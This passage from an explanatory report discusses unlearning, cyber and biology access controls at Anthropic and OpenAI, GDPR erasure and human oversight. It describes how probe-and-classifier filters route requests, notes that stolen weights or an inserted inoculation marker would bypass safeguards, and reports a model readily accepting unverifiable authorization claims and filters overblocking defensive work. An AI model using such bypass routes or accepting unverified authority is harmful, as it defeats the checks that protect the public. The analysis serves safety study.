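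Lee and colleagues tested whether knowledge improves refusal by varying the share of correct answers in the second stage from 30% to 100%. They measured *selectivity*, which is 1 minus the refusal rate on benign questions divided by the refusal rate on hazardous ones. Ordinary refusal training scores 0.49 in the table above and token inoculation 0.66. Across 24 runs on multiple-choice questions, models that kept more hazardous knowledge were more selective, with a rank correlation of 0.54, where 1 is a perfect match.

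This moderate correlation supports part of the argument, but the experiment taught the model wrong answers instead of using unlearning, and it measured refusals in biology rather than the ability to spot a flaw in code. A developer could also avoid the problem by using a separate model as the safeguard. The public model could then lose the dangerous knowledge while the safeguard kept it, as long as nobody outside the company could query the safeguard directly.

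Lee and colleagues also had to decide how much of the biology text to mark. Marking too little left more hazardous knowledge available, and marking too much damaged virology. The best share depended on the question format, at about 41% of sentences for multiple-choice questions and 65% for open-ended ones. They note that what counts as hazardous also differs between deployments, and that they have no way to adjust for this without marking the text and training the model again.

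### Access controls at Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both dealt with context by controlling who could use a model's dangerous abilities. Anthropic released one model under two names on 1 September. Claude Fable 5.1 is available to everyone, and Claude Mythos 5.1 is for vetted people and organizations. Anthropic reports that the two have "identical model weights", so only the safeguards around them differ. On Fable 5.1, a cybersecurity request goes through these steps:

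1. A probe, which is a small detector that reads the model's activations, screens every conversation and passes on anything that looks related to cybersecurity.
2. A separate language model examines the conversation and, together with the probe's result, decides whether to block it.
3. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked request.

The user therefore gets help from a weaker model instead of no help. In Anthropic's cyber capability tests, the filters triggered so consistently that Anthropic considers Fable 5.1 no more useful for these tasks than Opus 4.8. At release, Anthropic was already relaxing the biology safeguards for vetted users and planned to do the same for cybersecurity "in the near future". It also sells Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a business customer's code and suggest patches for a person to review. Customers benefit from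 the model's knowledge for that task without direct access to it.

Anthropic deliberately sets these filters to block some harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 blocked much less defensive coding than Fable 5, but more than Claude Opus 5, another of its models. A language model classified which of the sampled sessions were purely defensive, so the comparison depends on how that model interpreted their context.

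OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the general version reviews code and writes patches but refuses to write an exploit to demonstrate a flaw. OpenAI gave a small group of testers access to the advanced functions first and planned to include more defenders through a program called Daybreak.

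The general version also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. Two people can therefore get different answers to the same prompt, which unlearning alone can't achieve. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra doesn't refuse them all, OpenAI still relies on filters and monitoring, which it warns can slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive work.

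OpenAI began offering vetted access in February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). The news site TestingCatalog later reported that the program was expanding to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, who could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version fine-tuned for defensive work with fewer restrictions. A company can therefore give different groups models with different weights, but it has to train and test each one.

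Filters, vetting and refusals are access controls rather than unlearning, because the knowledge stays in the model. Anyone who stole the weights of Fable 5.1 would also have Mythos 5.1, without the probe, the filter or the vetting. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 built working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts against the JavaScript engine of an older version of Firefox, in a test that left out some of the browser's other defences. Token inoculation has the same weakness, because an attacker with the weights could insert the marker and get the answers. Lee and colleagues exclude such attackers.

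Vetting has to happen outside the conversation for a similar reason. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization that it can't verify.

A developer could combine the two approaches by giving the public an unlearned model and vetted users the original. If the public model leaked, or someone got past its filters, it would expose less of the dangerous knowledge, though relearning could bring some of it back. Defenders without access to the original would still lose the knowledge, and the developer would still have to guard the original. Unlearning could also interfere with a probe like Anthropic's, because methods such as RMU change the activations that the probe uses. The developer would have to retest the probe, and perhaps retrain it, after every removal.

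### Erasure requests under the GDPR

Requests to remove one person's data also depend on context, even though nobody has to define a dangerous subject, because the right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR has exceptions. A company can keep data to the extent that this is necessary for freedom of expression and information, a legal obligation, public health or a legal claim. Some archiving and research is also exempt. If the request rests on a person's objection to the processing, the company can refuse when it has overriding legitimate grounds.

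These rules often require someone to weigh competing interests. Suppose a private citizen and a mayor each ask a developer to remove their old fraud convictions from a model. A program that matches names would treat both requests alike, but voters have a stronger interest in the mayor's past. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Google Spain* (2014), under the law that preceded the GDPR, that a person's role in public life can affect this balance.

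The remedy in that case was also narrower than unlearning. A search engine can omit a page from the results for a person's name and still show it for other searches. If a developer removes a conviction from a model's weights, the information may be unavailable to everyone who asks about the case, including a historian who never mentions the name.

Xu and colleagues distinguish between the person who requests a removal, the party that authorizes it and the operator that carries it out. One party can hold several of these roles, and a fully automated system would authorize its own removals. Xu and colleagues also want each request to include a policy on when the information may return. If the private citizen later runs for mayor, someone will have to decide whether the conviction has become a matter of public interest.

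Even official bodies disagree about how privacy law applies to language models. As Xu and colleagues note, Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but the decision was set aside after a court challenge. An automated system trained on the regulator's decisions would have learned a rule that the court did not uphold.

### Which decisions need a person

Barez and colleagues think software can find and remove memorized private data and run standard compliance checks with little help. They expect people to be more important for identifying harmful knowledge in context and for complex regulatory decisions. Applied to an unlearning system, this leaves four decisions that need a person:

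| Decision | What software can do | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Draft the forget set and list subjects it might damage | What the request covers |
| Limits | Measure the remaining knowledge and the damage | How much of each is acceptable |
| Exceptions | Separate routine cases from disputed ones | Who keeps access, and which interest prevails |
| Acceptance | Run the tests and reject models that fail | Whether the tests suit the intended use |

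Software can make these decisions too, but only by applying a judgement that someone has already made, as when EvoMU gave forgetting and utility equal weight. Declaring limits in advance at least makes that judgement visible. Better forecasts would help people choose the target. *PreUnlearn* (2026) examines whether a developer can predict damage to other knowledge before unlearning begins. With a reliable forecast, a safety team could see which defensive skills a request would remove and narrow it.

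How much work human oversight takes depends on what people review. The first row of the table below applies GUARD's false-alarm rate to a million ordinary queries a day. The other figures, including all the review times, are invented.

| What people review | Number | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged queries | 3,300 a day | 5 minutes | 275 hours a day |
| Disputed erasure requests | 500 a month | 1 hour | 500 hours a month |
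| Users who apply for special access | 5,000 once | 30 minutes | 2,500 hours once |
| Removals of a capability | 10 a year | 40 hours | 400 hours a year |

Reviewing the queries that the filter flagged wrongly would take 34 people working eight hours a day, and more if they also had to check the correctly flagged ones. One person could review all the capability removals in less than three months. Vetting 5,000 users takes more work at first, but afterwards each can send thousands of queries without human review. Human oversight is therefore practical for rules, users and finished models, but probably not for individual queries.

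OpenAI reduces its own workload by asking users to review some of the actions its monitoring has paused. This can catch a mistake by the model, but it doesn't protect against a user who wants the harmful result.

People can also check samples of a program's decisions. To build their benchmark, Kale and Harris had GPT-5 identify the dual-use subject in each harmful request. They refined its instructions in batches of 100 examples, then had two graduate students check about 1,000 of the results, or 15%. The students disagreed about some cases, and their agreement was 0.81 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

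A random sample works well for finding common errors. If a program gets 1% of its decisions wrong, 300 randomly chosen decisions have a 95% chance of including at least one error. At an error rate of 0.1%, the same chance requires about 3,000 decisions. Such a sample could easily miss a rare but catastrophic mistake, so people would also need to check the most dangerous cases specifically.

There is a good case for automating more than Barez and colleagues suggest. A program can act within minutes of discovering a new danger. It also applies the same rule to every case, whereas a human reviewer who sees a hundred good proposals in a row may approve the next one without reading it. A program can run far more tests than a person could, and for some safety problems automated researchers have already found better training methods than people proposed. Automated review can also be better for privacy.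 Anthropic used a language model to grade samples of real traffic and combined the results with a method it says preserves privacy, whereas human graders would have had to read the conversations.

How much to automate should depend partly on whether someone can undo a mistake. A filter that blocks too much is easy to switch off, so software could block a newly discovered danger at once and leave a person to review the decision the next day. Changes to the model's weights are harder to reverse. The developer can keep a copy of the old model after removing a capability, but keeping one after an erasure request may defeat the purpose of the request. A developer can't take back published weights, so a person should approve the model before release, even if software did all the earlier work.
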